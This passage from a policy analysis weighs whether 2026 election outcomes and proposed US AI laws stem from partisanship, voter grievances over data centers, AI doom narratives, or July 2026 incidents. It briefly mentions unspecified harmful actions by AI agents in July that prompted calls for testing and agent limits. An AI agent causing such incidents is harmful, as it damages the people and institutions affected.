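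The safety groups' election results suggest that a candidate's party mattered more than AI. The Democrats Public First backed won and most of the Republicans lost, although it had backed both for similar reasons. All ten politicians targeted by two groups that wanted to make AI money a political liability lost their races, but Gage warns that most were Republicans in a very bad year for their party.

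Hashim (2026) concludes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the election would decide what happens to AI, although AI was a deciding issue for voters only in some local races and ballot measures. Before the election, the main bipartisan proposal was the FRONTIER Act, which would set up federal oversight of advanced models. Hashim expects Congress to pass a stronger bill early in 2027, with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. That would give safety campaigners much of what they want, but Trump would still have to sign it.

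### Which explanation fits the timing

The events of 2023 fit the narrative best. Two leaders quoted the extinction statement within five months of its publication, when no AI system had done anything comparable to what happened in July 2026. ChatGPT made governments pay attention to AI, and the statement gave them a way to describe one of its dangers.

Governments were moving away from AI risk in 2025, even though AI kept improving and Yudkowsky and Soares published their book that September. A new American administration and competition with China explain this retreat much better than incidents or doom stories do. The retreat is evidence that doom stories alone can't produce regulation.

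Coxon's post can't have caused the 2026 Sanders and Casar bill, because they announced the bill before the post appeared. The July incidents came before the bill and may have encouraged them, though Sanders had been warning about AI for longer than that. Their proposal to ban superintelligence permanently came from stories of AI doom. The incident reports alone would have supported stricter testing and tighter limits on agents, but hardly a permanent ban.

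The vote against data centers is consistent with ordinary grievances. Public opinion had turned against them by March, well before the July incidents and Coxon's resignation, and people objected to electricity bills, water use and buildings that employed hardly anyone. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said at the event Mills covered that voters felt the world was spinning faster and was less and less in their control, rather than being angry about one specific thing AI had done. Persily thought AI executives' public warnings, about jobs as well as other dangers, had strengthened such feelings. The narrative may therefore have contributed a little to the vote by making people distrust an industry they already disliked.

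The laws the new Congress passes in 2027 will help distinguish these influences. A moratorium on data centers would mostly address voters' complaints about utility bills and land. Mandatory incident reports and outside testing would respond to what AI agents did in July. A ban on superintelligence would be hard to explain without the influence of the people who have been predicting doom since the early 2000s.
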